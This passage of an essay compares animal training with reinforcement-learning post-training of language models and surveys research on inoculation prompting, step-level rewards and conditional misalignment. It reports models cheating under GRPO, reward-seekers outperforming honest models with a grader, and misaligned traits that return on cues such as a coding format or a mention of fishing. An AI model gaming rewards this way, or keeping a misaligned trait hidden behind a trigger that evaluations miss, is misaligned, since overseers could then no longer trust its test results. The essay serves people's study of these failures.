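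| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating | Cheating when the prompt forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| GRPO with inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Inoculation left most of the cheating in place. The tasks and prompts differed from those in *Countdown-Code*, and a poorly chosen prompt could explain some of the difference in results. The penalty under the default prompt reduced cheating much more, but it did not put cheating on cue, because cheating disappeared under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from cheating often enough for reward to strengthen the behavior. The differences in correct solutions are less certain because they are about as large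 as the variation between runs.

### Cues that bring an inoculated trait back

A trainer can avoid prompting a dog to bark by not saying "speak", but a developer cannot control what users type, and inoculated models often respond to much more than the original request. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in models inoculated while learning to write insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) likewise found that prompts similar in form to the original request could trigger misbehavior even when they meant the opposite. These responses break Pryor's rule that a behavior should not occur in response to a different cue.

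The pattern resembles stimulus generalization. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revived the trait more strongly when they produced internal activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than measures based only on its text. For a pigeon, the corresponding measure of similarity is the difference in wavelength between two colors.

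One possible remedy is a cue that users cannot type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English description of the trait with a newly trained token. When users typed the English label, 12 to 32 percent of answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation, and at most 8 percent were after training with the new token. But the method failed on two other tasks, and one of three models also lost some of a desired trait. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every cue that resembled the training prompt still increased misalignment, even though that prompt also used an invented token.

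Trainers can also change how a model responds to the cue. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to give the same clean answers it gives without the prompt.

The problem matters in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models with reinforcement learning, as Dubiński and colleagues note. In their experiments, the trait still leaked, though less, when a model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included reasoning. But inoculation reduced misbehavior under ordinary prompts, so it may still be better to use a cue that leaks than to use none.

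### Marking the right moment

A click marks which of the dog's movements earned the food, even if the food arrives a few seconds later. A neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years uses beeps the same way. As long as the beeps are reliable, the food can become intermittent and gradually rarer.

In the earlier example, a comment opens with a compliment and then repairs a poem's meter. GRPO gives both parts the same advantage of +1.67. A step-level reward could instead give the compliment 0 and the repair +1.67, so the compliment would not be reinforced for appearing next to good advice. Token-level rewards divide the answer even more finely. Either method needs a judge that can identify which part helped, and a judge biased toward compliments would reward the wrong part.

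Rewarding only the outcome can let the steps that lead to it drift. *RightDiff* (2026) describes training models to compare two answers, explain the difference and choose the better one. One version earned reward only for choosing correctly, while the other also earned reward if its reasons matched a reference explanation. Over 200 training steps, both learned to choose about equally well, but the first version's reasons moved steadily further from the reference. That version remained competitive on simple benchmarks but failed on harder ones, where superficial shortcuts no longer led to the right choice.

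Rewarding intermediate steps creates a different risk, which is that the learner can repeat a step instead of finishing the task. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the example of a simulated agent that must reach the corner of a grid and gets a bonus for passing through the center. The agent may circle the center to collect the bonus repeatedly. If each visit earns 1 point and the goal earns 5, six visits are worth more than reaching the corner.

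The developer can prevent this by rewarding progress and charging for its loss:

reward for a step = progress after the step − progress before it

If the center counts as 0.5, entering it earns 0.5 and going back to the start loses 0.5, so a full circle earns nothing. The 2023 paper uses a different method, in which the training program learns to ignore a misleading bonus.

A click and a step-level reward both mark the useful part of a behavior. But a click keeps its value only if food follows it often enough, and a trainer who sees a dog repeating a step to earn clicks can stop clicking. A bonus in the reward function counts in full every time unless the developer changes the rule.

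### Practicing in different places

A dog that learns to sit in a park class may not sit at home, because it cannot tell whether the cue was the word, the park, the trainer or the cookie in the trainer's hand. Trainers therefore vary the places and people, and gradually add distractions such as another dog running past.

This problem is especially difficult for dogs that search for drugs or explosives. Caldicott, Pike and colleagues (2024), in *Odour generalisation and detection dog training*, explain that the smell of a substance changes with its age, its place of manufacture, the temperature and whatever lies next to it. Yet trainers often use a single sample of each target, so a dog may miss an amount much larger or smaller than the one it practiced with. Generalizing too much also causes harm, because a false alarm can close an event or lead the police to detain an innocent person.

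Training dogs with more samples can make them generalize more or less, depending on the samples. In a study by DeGreeff and colleagues that the review describes, training with additional chemicals from the same family made dogs less likely to respond to new ones, apparently because they learned to tell the chemicals apart. Training with a second chemical from a different family helped them generalize. Smells, unlike colors, have no agreed scale of similarity, so trainers cannot easily predict which additional sample will help.

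Developers can vary the prompts, tasks and software environments used in training. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tests this on models that work through a computer's command line. From one starting point, reinforcement learning raised scores on the training tasks but lowered them on other benchmarks, which is consistent with cheating. After more varied fine-tuning, the same reinforcement learning raised scores on both. The researchers think a model with the necessary skills has less need for shortcuts.

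Training in varied settings stops an animal from relying on a cue only if that cue also varies. Suppose a detection dog practices in 50 buildings, but its handler always knows where the sample is. The dog can succeed in every building by watching the handler. Adding more buildings will not prevent this, so the trainer must hide samples without telling the handler.

The grader plays a similar role in post-training. Højmark and colleagues note that a wider range of tasks is not enough to distinguish a competent reward-seeker from a model whose goals match its developer's, and in *Physics of RL*'s simulations, variety helped reward-seeking take over. Varied training matches the animal practice well when the unwanted cue is the wording of a prompt, but much less well when it is the grader.

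### Choosing a task or a starting point that suits the learner

When their chickens scratched instead of standing still, the Brelands turned the scratching into a dancing act. Language model developers can seldom change the task to suit a model's habits, because they need the model to write code regardless, but they can choose the checkpoint from which reward training starts.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built starting points whose habits they knew exactly. They gave Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, multiple-choice questions labeled either A or B. The questions were identical apart from the labels. Using 1,500 example answers, they taught the model to play two characters:

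- Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B.
- Bob answers questions labeled B and refuses those labeled A.

After this fine-tuning, the model chose Alice and Bob about half the time each. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to choose Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on questions labeled A and fell from 40 percent to zero on those labeled B. Training on questions labeled B instead led the model to choose Bob and produced the opposite changes in accuracy.

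The reward never favored refusing a question labeled B. The model came to refuse all of them because the starting model had one character that both answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. The model could still answer the B questions, since they were the same as the A questions.

Training on more labels did not solve the problem. In an experiment with six labels, the model started with 20 characters, each answering a different set of three labels. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the character that answered those three, and accuracy on the other labels fell to zero.

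A third experiment labeled questions by year and started with characters that each refused every question after a cutoff year of 2024, 2025 or 2026. Training on 2025 questions made the 2025 character dominant, and further training on 2026 questions then made the 2026 character dominant. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. Regularly updating a model on recent tasks could therefore leave it misbehaving on the next year's tasks.

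Barzdukas and colleagues call these models deliberately simple and artificial, and do not claim that ordinary checkpoints contain such neatly separated characters. The experiments show that two parts of a starting model's behavior can rise or fall together, but not how a developer could find such a combination in advance. The researchers also proved that when two habits earn equal reward, the one that starts ahead extends its lead, and Geodesic credits them with the first proof of this.

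Attempts to create better starting points have had mixed results. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining cut a misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Post-training weakened the effect without removing it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained one of the company's own models on that study's documents about misaligned AI. The model behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behavior.

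Picking another checkpoint is only partly like what the Brelands did, because they changed the task to suit the chicken, while the developer changes the learner to suit the task. It is more like choosing a retriever to fetch ducks, except that a dog trainer knows roughly what a retriever will do. A developer may have to run the reward training to find out which habits a checkpoint favors.

### Letting a behavior go unrewarded

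Users can't extinguish a released model's compliments by ignoring them, as an owner would with a dog's pawing, because the model's weights are fixed. The developer has to change the behavior through training, either by filtering the data for the next model or by training the existing one further.

Filtering training data removes examples that a future model would otherwise imitate, as when OpenAI filtered out data containing creature words. It doesn't change a model that has already learned the habit, and the next model may still learn it from a reward that favors it. Further training can change the existing model by giving it better answers to imitate or by scoring the habit lower. This is closer to teaching a dog to sit when visitors arrive than to ignoring the dog when it paws.

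Training that seems to remove a behavior may only limit it to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The models could then pass the usual tests for emergent misalignment but still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code.

Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions even when 90 percent of its training examples were insecure code. When the prompt asked for the coding format, the rate was 25 percent, and it was still 22.3 percent when only 20 percent of the training examples were insecure code.

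In another experiment, the researchers mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with harmless recipes for other food. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip. Like cue training, this mix paired one behavior with fish and another with everything else. So a contrast that confines a wanted trait to its cue can also hide a harmful trait behind a cue the developer has not noticed.

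When an animal's response has faded in one place, it often returns when the animal goes back to where it learned the response, which psychologists call renewal. Extinction in animals and retraining in language models work differently, but after either one, the old behavior can return when the original cues do. The trainer should therefore test for the old behavior with the cues that were present when the learner acquired it.

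Further training can also remove a behavior the developer wants to keep. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning could erase a behavior that researchers had deliberately taught a model while leaving the model's abilities intact, so a test of ability alone would not have detected the loss.

### A neuroscientist's list of lessons

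The neuroscientist who trains rats with beeps also compiled six lessons from operant conditioning for people who fine-tune language models. The table lists them in the neuroscientist's order, from most to least promising.

| Practice with animals | Suggestion for language models |
|---|---|
| Train them when they are young | Start feedback as soon as the model shows any good or bad behavior, and continue throughout training |
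| Mark the exact moment | Have raters indicate where the reasoning went right or wrong |
| After an error, show the correct response and repeat the trial | Find a better option that the model considered at that point, then test it again on the same prompt |
| Vary the cues that do not matter | Train in many realistic settings, sometimes with misleading cues |
| Reward a response to one cue but not to the most similar other cue | None, because the author considers the application self-evident |
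| Keep rewarding a behavior after formal training ends | Keep training after release if users can change the model's weights |

The author is not an AI researcher, reports knowing very little about current practice, and expects that developers already use some of these ideas. In the first version of the list, the author assumed that released models keep learning from each user's feedback. After readers explained that weights are normally fixed after release, the author revised the list and moved the suggestions that depended on such learning to the end.

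The first suggestion rests partly on speculation that young mammals learn easily because they depend on their parents. A model has no parents, and early in pretraining it may not yet have learned enough for feedback about honesty to mean much. The author proposes testing whether early training makes good behavior harder to undo.

The fifth lesson comes with a warning that the trainer must introduce the contrast before the response is too well established, because otherwise the animal rarely does anything else that the trainer could reward. Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when nearly every rollout contains the unwanted habit. A developer can get around this by supplying examples of the right behavior, but an animal trainer can do this only for movements they can guide the animal through.

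One proposal for models that do learn from individual users is to divide each adjustable weight into three parts. The first would stay fixed at its value on release, the second would adapt quickly to a user's feedback and soon return to zero, and the third would change and fade much more slowly. A user who rewarded flattery for an afternoon would have little lasting effect, but months of such feedback could still shift the model somewhat.
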